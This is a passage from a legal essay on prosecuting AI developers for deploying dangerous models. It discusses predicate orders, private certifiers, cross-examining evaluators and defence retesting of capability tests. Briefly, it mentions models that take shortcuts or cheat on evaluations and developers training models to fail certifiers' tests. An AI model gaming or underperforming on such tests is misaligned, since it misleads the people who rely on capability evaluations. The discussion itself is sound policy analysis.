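| Terrorist designation | One federal appeals court, within 30 days, for the designated group only | Nothing about whether it was valid |

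The leading case on price limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Congress had let a Price Administrator set maximum prices to hold down wartime inflation, and had made it a crime to exceed them wilfully. Prosecutors in Massachusetts charged several people with selling wholesale beef above the maximum price. The defendants had never protested against the price regulation, but at trial they offered evidence that it did not meet the Act's standards. The judge excluded the evidence, and juries convicted them.

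The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It saw no objection to splitting the case, so that the agency and the special court decided whether the regulation was valid and the jury decided whether the defendants had wilfully disobeyed it. Railways and shippers had been subject to a similar rule for decades. They could not defend a departure from a published freight rate by arguing that the rate was unreasonable, unless they had first established this before the regulator.

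The Court limited its holding in *Yakus*. It required the separate procedure to give people an adequate chance to be heard. It did not decide whether a court could convict a seller who was still diligently pursuing a challenge, or whether a seller could always argue that a regulation was unconstitutional on its face. Congress soon relaxed the scheme by letting defendants ask the trial court for permission to bring a late challenge in the special court. In *Estep v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court also let men who had completed the military draft process argue at trial that the draft board had no factual basis for its decision.

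A price limit also applies to a whole industry, whereas a finding that a model is dangerous concerns one company. A deportation order is a better comparison because it concerns a particular person. It is a crime to return to the United States without permission after deportation, and the prosecutor normally has to prove that the deportation order existed but not that it was correct. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), an immigration judge had ordered the defendants' deportation after a group hearing. He did not properly explain how they could apply to stay, and he accepted their uninformed decisions not to appeal. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors could not use these orders as conclusive proof of an element of the crime, because the defects in the hearing had deprived the men of judicial review.

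The majority said that an administrative finding that plays a critical role in a later criminal punishment must be open to some meaningful review. It called this use of such findings "troubling" even with that safeguard. It attributed the *Yakus* decision to the war, to the case's concern with general regulations, and above all to the availability of review in another court.

An order may be wrong even if it was open to review. In *United States v. Palomar-Santiago* (2021), officials had removed a Mexican man from the country because of a drink-driving conviction. Six years after his removal, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such convictions were not a valid ground for removal. The man later returned, and prosecutors charged him for doing so. The Court unanimously held that the mistake did not excuse him from showing, as Congress now requires, that he had used the available appeals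 and had been denied judicial review. A developer that missed the deadline for appeal would probably be in the same position, even if it discovered the stray answer file a month later.

### Fast orders and people who could not appeal

Ordinary appeals may take longer than a model's commercial life, and the government might want to stop a deployment within days. Congress faced a similar problem with "designer drugs", whose makers changed a molecule slightly so that it was no longer on the list of controlled substances. Adding a new drug to the list typically took 6 to 12 months. In 1984, Congress let the Attorney General add one temporarily on 30 days' notice if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". A temporary listing lasted a year and could be extended by six months while the permanent process continued. Congress doubled both periods in 2012.

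*Touby v. United States* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a couple who had a home laboratory for making a drug called Euphoria while it was temporarily listed as a controlled substance. Under the statute, a temporary listing was "not subject to judicial review". The Court nevertheless agreed with the government that a defendant could challenge the listing as a defence to prosecution, and it upheld the scheme partly for that reason. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a separate opinion, thought the Constitution required this opportunity.

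Of the five offences, this one gives defendants the most opportunity to challenge the earlier decision at trial. A judge decides whether the Attorney General considered the right factors and made the required findings. The jury still does not decide how dangerous the drug is, and the prosecutor never has to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant also has to raise the challenge in time. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Holds Constitutional Challenge to Prosecution Was Untimely* describes how Michael O'Brien argued that officials had listed the drug methylone under an unconstitutional delegation of power. He lost that argument because he raised it too late.

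The couple in *Touby* also complained that the Attorney General could both list a drug and prosecute people for making it. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the separation of powers concerns how authority is divided between the branches of government, not within the executive branch. Congress could therefore let the Justice Department both issue orders against AI models and prosecute developers who ignored them. This would not be a good idea, since the officials making the finding would have an interest in winning the later trial, and a separate department could easily make the finding instead.

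Even when Congress closes off most challenges to an order, a defendant may still be able to argue that it is not the kind of order the statute makes it a crime to disobey. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), prosecutors charged a demolition company with failing to follow federal rules on wetting and removing asbestos. The Clean Air Act made it a crime to violate an "emission standard". The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could argue at trial that the rules were not an emission standard. It also agreed with that argument, because the rules told contractors how to work but did not limit how much asbestos they released. The company could not have argued that the agency had acted arbitrarily or skipped a procedural step. Similarly, a developer might argue that an order falls outside a statute covering only unaided attacks because it describes an attack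 in which an engineer helped, but the developer could not argue that the certifier had miscounted the successes.

Sometimes the person on trial never had a right to appeal the official finding. Under section 1189 of title 8 of the US Code, the Secretary of State can designate a foreign group as a terrorist organisation if it threatens American security and either engages in terrorism or "retains the capability and intent" to do so. The group can ask a court to review the designation, but people charged with supporting the group cannot dispute it at their trial.

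*United States v. Afshari* (2005) concerned people accused of raising money for the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the crime depended on whether the Secretary had designated the group, not on whether the designation was valid. It distinguished *Mendoza-Lopez* because the men there were disputing orders against themselves, and because the Mujahedin-e Khalq had its own right to judicial review. In 2001, another appeals court had held that the State Department denied the group due process, but it left the designation in force while the department reconsidered.

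A cloud company that hosts another developer's model could be in the same position as the fundraisers. If the developer decided an appeal was not worthwhile, the host could face prosecution based on a finding it had no right to contest.

EU law is more generous to defendants. In *E and F* (2010), German prosecutors had charged two people with raising money for a Turkish group on the EU's terrorist list. The EU's Court of Justice held that the listing was invalid for part of the period because the Council of the EU had given no reasons for it, and that an invalid listing could not support a conviction. The defendants could challenge the listing's validity at their trial because they had no clear right to challenge it directly.

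English and Canadian courts also give weight to whether the defendant had an earlier opportunity to challenge the decision. In *R v Wicks* (1997), the House of Lords did not let a man charged with ignoring a planning notice defend himself by attacking the council's motives, because Parliament had provided a detailed system of appeals. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998), it let a passenger who had smoked on a train challenge the ban at his trial because he had had no realistic opportunity to do so before. He still lost. The Supreme Court of Canada took an approach similar to *Wicks* in *R v Consolidated Maybrun Mines* (1998), in which a company had ignored an environmental order without using its right of appeal to a specialist board.

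### What a fair order would need

The most important condition is a real chance of judicial review before anyone risks prison. A 30-day deadline may be long enough to file an appeal, but the developer also needs the certifier's records and enough time to repeat the test. Anyone else the order binds, such as a cloud host, should have the same right of appeal or be able to contest the finding at trial.

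How closely a court reviews the finding matters as much as whether a court reviews it at all. American courts often ask only whether an agency had "substantial evidence" for its finding, and in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) the Supreme Court said that this threshold is "not high". In the running example, a court might well uphold the department's finding even if it did not think the model had succeeded in half of attempts. If a prison sentence will depend on the finding, Congress should let a judge hear the experts and decide the capability question afresh.

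Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call due process concerns about a licensing system for AI models "negligible", although they advise regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Their view is more plausible for a licence, where a developer asks permission to release something new, than for an order that makes a particular company's lawful product the basis for a prison sentence. They also warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, which will tempt legislators to shorten the hearings that make this kind of offence defensible.

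The order also has to reach the people it binds. American law generally treats publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as notice to everyone. Justice Lewis Powell doubted in *Adamo* that a small contractor would read it. There are so few frontier developers that the government has no good reason to rely on publication. An official can deliver the order to the company and to the executives who control deployment, and keep proof of delivery.

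The order should name the model, the test and the result, give reasons, and set out exactly what the developer must not do and how to appeal. It could identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anybody alters them. The hash would make it easy to prove that the developer deployed the same files. But even a little further training would change it, so the developer could easily evade the order, just as makers of designer drugs evade bans by slightly altering a molecule.

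The department could extend the order to any model derived from the original. Prosecutors could usually prove where a model came from using the developer's training records, without testing its capability. But further training might remove the dangerous ability, so the developer would need a quick way to have the new version tested and released from the order. An expiry date would also help, because the government would have to make its case again to continue the restriction, as it does with temporary drug listings.

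### Whether a private certifier can make the finding

In the example, the certifier supplies the test result and the department makes the finding. Congress could instead make deploying the model a crime as soon as the certifier, a private company, signed the certificate. This would be faster but probably unconstitutional.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives jointly set binding wages and hours for other producers. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the private parties might have interests opposed to those of the businesses they regulated. Congress then passed another law, under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*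 (1940).

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same distinction to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company calculated the projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to decide how much telecoms companies had to pay. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company was subordinate to the FCC, made no policy, and produced figures that had no legal effect until the FCC approved them.

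A certifier exercises judgment, since its choice of tasks, tools and scoring rules can change whether a model crosses the threshold. The case for leaving the final decision to the agency is therefore stronger than it was for the FCC.

Courts are now considering the limits of private regulatory power in cases about horse racing. In 2020, Congress authorised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervision. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the Authority's rulemaking power was unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject its policy choices. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the Authority's rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking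 system have upheld it.

The courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could not constitutionally investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's approval. The FTC could reverse a fine later, but by then private investigators might already have searched an owner's property and the Authority might have punished him. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in his trailer. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban.

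The court compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police department and the mayor reviewing the fines afterwards. The enthusiasts would plainly be enforcing the law. The judges contrasted this with the stock market, where a private body also polices brokers but the Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate and sue on its own, take over enforcement, or remove the body's directors.

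The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton as saying that the Authority "lacks the final say" over rulemaking and enforcement. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the enforcement system in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*. FBT Gibbons reported in July 2026 that the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold.

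The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the U.S. Supreme Court on 15 May to hear the case, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's response included a *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) dated 28 August. If the justices take the case, they may settle how closely an agency must supervise a private enforcer.

A certifier that only tests models and advises the department should be safe under either court's approach. A certifier whose finding made deployment a crime, with no agency able to overrule it, would probably fail under both, since even the Sixth Circuit relied on the private body not having the final say. The Sixth Circuit might accept a certificate that takes effect at once but that the department can later cancel, but the Fifth Circuit would probably object that the developer had to withdraw its model before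 any official had considered the evidence. Licensing the certifier would not solve this, because a licence approves the certifier in general and not its particular findings.

If an agency makes the decision, officials might sign whatever the certifier sends them, or refuse to act against a company with friends in government. The FCC's rules treated the private company's projections as approved if the commission did nothing for 14 days, and the arrangement still survived. An official should have to read the evidence before deploying a model becomes a crime, even if automatic approval may be acceptable for telephone charges. Congress could require the department to decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons, particularly if it rejects the certifier's finding.

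### Whether disobedience is enough

The best argument for a predicate order is that the developer knows whether the law covers its model. An executive who has received an order naming her model doesn't need to guess what "most domains" means or whether somebody will invent better tools next year. Releasing the model before the order is not a crime. She can also contest the finding without risking prison. In *Yakus*, the Supreme Court thought this was an advantage over most criminal laws, whose validity people can test only by risking a violation. Experts can spend weeks on the capability dispute before a specialist judge, instead of a few days before a jury, and the result can apply to everybody who wants to deploy the model.

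The executive may still be innocent of the wrong that matters most to her, releasing a model with the forbidden capability. Suppose a department issues 20 orders, each on evidence that makes the capability about 70 per cent likely. On average, six of the models will be under the threshold. An executive who deploys one of those six has disobeyed the government but has not released a model with the capability. Justice Robert Jackson made a similar objection in his dissent in *United States v. Spector* (1952). He argued that the government should not avoid criminal safeguards by calling a deportation hearing civil and then use the result as conclusive proof in a criminal trial.

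Supporters can reply that ignoring an official order is wrong even if the order is mistaken, at least when there was a fair way to appeal. I think this argument justifies a modest penalty.

Companies could not be allowed to obey only the orders they agreed with. But a 20-year sentence is hard to justify for disobedience alone. The reason for such a long sentence would be that the model could help kill people or bring down essential services, so the prosecutor should have to prove that it could.

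Congress could divide the offence into two tiers. Knowingly defying an order might carry up to two years in prison, and the defendant could not dispute the finding at trial. A longer maximum would apply only if the prosecutor also proved to the jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the model had the capability. *Apprendi* would require that proof anyway, because the capability would raise the maximum sentence. The developer would then have a strong reason to obey the order while appealing, and nobody would serve 20 years on the basis of an official finding that was only probably correct.

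The other serious weakness is that a predicate order does nothing about a model that nobody has examined. A developer that trains a dangerous model in secret and releases it has disobeyed no order, and the most secretive developer would be the least likely to receive one. If a developer publishes the model's files, an order the next day may stop it from distributing them but will not recover the copies already downloaded.

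A separate duty to submit large models for testing before deployment would close much of this gap. The prosecutor could convict a developer that skipped the test by proving that the model was large enough to be covered and that the developer never submitted it, again without proving what the model could do. But a developer could hide a model from both the department and the prosecutor, so the government would still need a way to find large training runs, such as inspecting data centres or requiring cloud companies to report them.

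## The defendant's right to question the certifier and retest the model

If a prosecutor cannot rely on a disobeyed order, or wants the longer sentence reserved for dangerous models, they have to prove to a jury what the model can do. The threshold certificate is the obvious evidence, but in an American criminal trial, someone who knows how the certifier ran the test usually has to come to court and answer the defence lawyer's questions.

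### Why the signature isn't enough

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court read this to exclude an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if it was made for use in a prosecution. A judge cannot admit such a statement just because it seems trustworthy.

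The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to forensic laboratories in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had used sworn laboratory certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine. State law treated the certificates as prima facie evidence of their contents, and the analysts did not testify. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule, but lost five to four. The majority thought cross-examination might reveal which tests the analysts had run, how error-prone those tests were, and whether the analysts had the skill to interpret them. A threshold certificate written for a prosecution is almost the same kind of document, so being neutral does not exempt a certifier from cross-examination.

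A colleague can't testify in place of the person who did the test. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave by the trial, so the state called another analyst from the same laboratory to present the report. The substitute understood the method but had not seen this test, and could not say whether his colleague had taken shortcuts or why he was on leave. The Supreme Court held that the driver had a right to question the analyst who had done the test.

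In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), analyst Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. Arizona instead called another expert, Greggory Longoni, who described what her records said and gave his own "independent opinion" that the items were drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support his opinion, and they support it only if they are true, he is offering them as true. A certifier's new head of testing would have the same difficulty if she told a jury, "My predecessor's notes record 14 successes, and in my opinion the model is over the threshold."

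She might try giving the opinion without mentioning the notes. Lower courts disagree about whether *Smith* allows this. Most seem to think it does not, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. (Jesse Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules.)

Courts in other countries are more willing to accept written evidence in place of live testimony. English judges may admit an expert's written report without the expert testifying if that would be fair. Canadian drug prosecutors can use an analyst's certificate, and the defendant needs the court's permission to summon the analyst. In *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that a conviction may rest mainly on an absent witness's statement if the safeguards are strong enough.

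### Certificates written for a regulator

Not every certificate is testimonial, because the test is the document's primary purpose. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial, but it suggested that a laboratory record made mainly for accreditation or quality control would not be. The test may change. When the Court declined to hear *Franklin v. New York* (2025), two justices separately called for reexamining this area of law.

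Suppose a certifier tests a model in January because the developer has applied for a licence, and prosecutors charge the developer in October over something else it did with the model. The certifier wrote the January certificate to help an official decide on the licence, so the certificate is probably not testimonial. It would almost certainly be testimonial if investigators had asked for the test after opening a criminal inquiry. A certifier that routinely sent every positive result to prosecutors would have trouble arguing that its certificates were merely regulatory.

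Even a regulatory certificate has to satisfy the ordinary rule against hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. The federal exception for official records does not let prosecutors use an agency's investigative findings against a criminal defendant. Prosecutors might argue that a private certifier's report is a routine business record, but a judge can reject a record that looks untrustworthy.

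Prosecutors can use a certificate more easily for purposes other than proving that its findings are correct. If the charge is disobeying an order, they offer the order to show that it existed, and its accuracy doesn't matter. If the chief executive received the certificate before release, they can offer the certificate to show that she had been warned. The judge would then have to tell jurors not to treat it as proof that the warning was correct.

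### Teams, scripts and AI graders

A capability evaluation may involve a dozen people and several programs, but the Supreme Court said in *Melendez-Diaz* that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled a sample or maintained a machine. Federal appeals courts have also tended not to treat raw machine output as a witness's statement. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit let a laboratory director interpret blood-test data without testimony from the technicians who had operated the instruments. Whom prosecutors must call about an AI test therefore depends on who or what produced each part of the result.

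| Part of the result | What the prosecutor probably needs |
|---|---|
| A script logged that the model had opened the target file | A witness who can explain the script and show that the log is genuine |
| An engineer decided that three disputed runs were successes | The engineer, or another expert who has scored those runs afresh from the logs |
| Another AI model graded the runs | An expert who can show that the grader is reliable |
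| A technician copied the model onto the test computers | Usually only a record of the copying, although a gap in it would weaken the case |

The best single witness is someone who supervised the runs and read the logs herself. A director who signed the certificate after a short briefing would be a poor choice, because she could answer most questions only by repeating what her staff had told her.

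If the key employee has left, the certifier can have a new expert run the attack again and testify about what she saw, since testing leaves a model's files unchanged. There is therefore little excuse for prosecuting on the absent employee's notes. Many drug laboratories lack this option because testing can use up the sample.

AI graders are harder to fit into these rules because nobody can cross-examine them. The defence can only question the expert who chose the grader, and her evidence may make it seem more reliable than it is. For example, a grader might agree with human reviewers on 190 of 200 practice runs, or 95 per cent, but if all ten disagreements involved models that had taken a shortcut, it is unreliable on the kind of run in dispute. Human reviewers should score the disputed runs. The certifier should also keep a copy of the grader, since a company that hosts it may update or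 withdraw it before trial.

### Whether a judge would let the jury hear the expert

The prosecutor also has to persuade the judge that the expert's method is reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine scientific evidence before jurors hear it. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Judges need not apply every factor. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

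Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, her testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. The rule-makers added this standard of proof to the text in 2023 because many judges had been leaving such questions to jurors. The standard governs only whether jurors hear the evidence, and they must still be convinced of the capability beyond reasonable doubt.

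If a certifier claims that a model completes a defined attack in half of attempts under a written protocol, another laboratory can easily test this by repeating the runs. A claim that the model could break into real company networks is much harder to test, because nobody may lawfully attack a network without its owner's permission. The certifier could get better evidence about real networks by testing the model on copies of them, with the owners' agreement. If the certifier has evidence only about practice networks, the judge should limit its expert's testimony to those networks.

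Peer review is likely to be a weak point because certifiers write tests for new models faster than journals can review them. A certifier could publish its general method and pay an independent group to check each new version, but a protocol that only its authors have seen would be neither published nor independently checked.

The error rate is hard to establish for the reasons given earlier, although running the test on older models with well-measured abilities would help. The certifier can control its standards more easily, by fixing the number of runs, the tools and the scoring rule in advance and recording every departure from them. If it stopped after 20 runs because the score had just moved above 50 per cent, the defendant could discover the early stop by checking the written plan.

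Researchers broadly accept that giving a model tasks shows something about its abilities, but they disagree on how to treat cheating, as METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. That disagreement would matter more in states that still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), which allows evidence from a scientific method only if the method is generally accepted in its field.

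A certifier can apply a good method badly, for example by testing the wrong version of the model or leaving an answer file on the network. Since 2023 it has been harder for judges to leave such errors to the jury. I expect most judges would admit a careful evaluation but restrict what the expert could conclude from it. She might be allowed to describe the 20 runs but not to say that the model is "scientifically certain" to exceed the threshold.

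### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it is less clear what applies when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such evidence to the reliability standards for experts.

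In May 2025, the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and other critics worried about the cost of experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

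In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and to require advance notice and, except in exceptional circumstances, an expert. It did not send the new draft out for comment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who addressed the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

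The rule would have less effect on capability trials than its title suggests. A log of the tested model breaking into a network records an event, not the model's opinion. An AI grader's conclusion that the break-in counts as a success is much closer to expert opinion. But a prosecutor would nearly always call a witness from the certifier, and Rule 702 already covers that witness's reliance on the grader.

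The draft's explanatory note may be more useful than the rule. It tells judges to ask whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent has access. Judges can already ask these questions about a threshold test. Ontario is moving faster, at least in civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it.

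### What a fair retest needs

Cross-examination alone is a weak way to find a bad test. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Massachusetts laboratory that had tested the powder in *Melendez-Diaz*, spent years faking drug results. She testified in court, but it was her colleagues who eventually noticed that something was wrong. Massachusetts courts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases in 2017 because of her. A defence expert who repeated her tests would have been much more likely to catch her than a lawyer questioning her.

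A developer who wants to repeat a capability test needs six things.

| What the defence needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, confirmed by its hash | The two sides test different models |
| The tasks and practice networks | The defence can't find a stray answer file or tell whether the attack was realistic |
| Complete logs of every run | Nobody can check how a success happened |
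| Failed and abandoned runs | The certifier may have reported only its best batch |
| Elicitation settings, including prompts, tools and token limits | A lower score may show only that the defence used worse tools |
| Enough computing power and time | The defence gets too few runs to learn anything |

The prompts given to an AI grader matter as well as those given to the tested model. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a civil case over a fatal explosion in Houston, in which 3M's expert produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during pretrial questioning. One prompt asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". If a certifier asked its AI grader to show how a run succeeded, jurors should know. In another civil case, a federal magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of an expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method, but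 the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

A retest will seldom settle the argument by itself. Language models usually vary their answers, so the defence should expect a similar success rate, not identical transcripts. Suppose the developer repeats the test and gets 8 successes in 20, against the certifier's 14. If the model's true success rate were 50 per cent, two such tests would differ by at least that much about 8 per cent of the time. Together, the tests give 22 successes in 40, or 55 per cent, which is too close to the limit to support a conviction. The sensible next step is a larger joint test, with both sides agreeing on the settings first.

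The cost of retesting depends heavily on the attack. If each run used 100 million tokens at $5 per million, 100 runs would cost $50,000. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but an accused employee might not be able to, and she might have lost access to the model. Federal courts can pay for experts when a defendant cannot afford them, and computing time should count as part of that expense.

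American constitutional law guarantees little of this. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate a child's clothing, and experts could not get useful results from stains that might have cleared Larry Youngblood of sexual assault. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence denies due process only if the police act in bad faith. DNA testing cleared Youngblood in 2000. A capability statute should therefore give the defence a right to retest the model, and bar the certificate from evidence if the certifier has lost what the defence needs for the retest.

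### What prosecutors must hand over

Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that helps the defendant. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted doing the killing himself. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence denies due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later cases made clear that favourable evidence includes evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

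The stray answer file would clearly qualify, and the certifier's other attempts probably would too. Suppose the certifier tried five sets of instructions, ran each 20 times, and got 6, 7, 8, 9 and 14 successes, but reported only the 14 on the certificate. A jury that knew the total was 44 successes in 100 runs might suspect that the best set was just lucky. The prosecution could reply that this set really was better, but the defence can raise the issue only if it knows about the other 80 runs.

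The prosecutor, like the defendant, may not know about favourable evidence the certifier holds. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) concerned a man on death row in Louisiana whose jury had never heard about inconsistent statements by eyewitnesses and a police informer. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must find out about favourable evidence known to "others acting on the government's behalf in the case", including the police. That duty would very likely extend to evidence known to a certifier that tested the model at investigators' request and then advised them on the charges.

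Courts have reached different results on whether to treat prosecutors as knowing what their experts know. In *In re Brown* (1998), California's Supreme Court treated a county crime laboratory as part of the prosecution team after it failed to pass on a test result suggesting that a man accused of murder had taken the drug PCP. But in *United States v. Stewart* (2006), the businesswoman Martha Stewart's appeal, the Second Circuit declined to treat prosecutors as knowing what their ink expert knew. The expert, a Secret Service laboratory director, was accused of lying at her trial about his part in the ink tests, but a jury later acquitted him of perjury. The court thought he had acted only as an expert witness and had no role in the investigation or strategy.

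By that reasoning, a certifier that tested the model for a licence and only later agreed to testify might be outside the team. The developer could seek a subpoena for the certifier's files, but it would have to describe fairly precisely what it wanted, which is difficult if it doesn't know the other 80 runs exist. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring every certifier to give both sides its complete test file before testifying.

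### Secret tests

The certifier may have good reasons not to publish that file. Competitors could copy its methods, developers could train their models to fail its tests, and others might use a log of a successful attack to repeat it. These reasons don't rule out showing the file to the defence.

Forensic software companies have raised similar objections for years. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the makers of many of the best tools are reluctant to expose methods that took years to develop. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, against a man charged with murder. The program had about 170,000 lines of source code. Its owner offered to let the defence inspect it on strict terms, which included taking notes only by hand and accepting a $1 million penalty for mishandling the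 company's secrets.

A New Jersey appeals court ordered fuller access under a protective order so that defence experts could prepare for a hearing on the program's reliability. It cited flaws found in similar programs and said judges should consider why the defence wants the code, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order can keep the code safe. Other courts have been less willing to order access. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access to the same program's code.

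The argument for access is stronger in a capability trial than it was with TrueAllele. TrueAllele's owner could cite years of validation studies, but a certifier may be using a practice network it wrote last month. The most valuable secret in the case is also the model, which the developer already has. If the certifier won't show its scoring code to a defence expert who has promised confidentiality, the judge should exclude the result.

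Hazardous details need tighter control. Federal law on child abuse images offers a workable approach. The defence may not have copies of the material but must have ample opportunity to examine it at a government facility. Similarly, a developer's expert could run a biological or cyber test on a secure computer at the certifier's site. She would need to work without prosecutors watching, or they would learn her client's strategy from her experiments.

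If the government has classified the test, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 applies. The defence must give notice of any classified information it expects to reveal, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether that information is relevant. The government can offer a summary or an admission instead, but at trial the substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. Describing a target as "a widely used industrial controller" might meet that standard, but replacing 20 logs with the sentence "the model completed the attack in 14 runs" would not, because the dispute is about how the model completed the attack. If the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the logs, the judge can strike the evidence or dismiss the charge.

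The Act does not let prosecutors prove guilt with evidence hidden from the defendant. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), jurors in a terrorism trial saw complete classified messages, but the defendant saw only edited versions. The Fourth Circuit held that this violated his right to confront the evidence, although it upheld his conviction because the other evidence was so strong. A prosecutor who wants to rely on a classified attack must therefore show the defendant whatever the jury sees.

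Preparing a separate test for trial would be easier. The certifier could use software flaws that manufacturers have since fixed, and let both sides examine everything. The test would be less useful afterwards, because developers could train on it, but that is a minor loss when a defendant could go to prison for 20 years.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts trust a computer system that defendants cannot check. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that the Post Office introduced in 1999, sometimes reported that money was missing from branches when none was. Over about 16 years, British authorities, most often the Post Office itself, prosecuted more than 900 branch operators and staff for theft, fraud or false accounting.

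English law once required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, its law-reform adviser, called it burdensome and ineffective. Judges returned to a common-law presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Formally, the defendant only has to produce some evidence of a fault. But in the Post Office prosecutions, that evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, and a branch manager had no way of knowing what to ask for.

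Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, challenged the Horizon accounting software at her trial in 2010. She had a defence expert, and Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified in person. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Misra's lawyer could cross-examine Jenkins but, without records of those bugs, could not ask him the right questions.

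The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in Horizon's records as a real loss and leaving defendants to show otherwise. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

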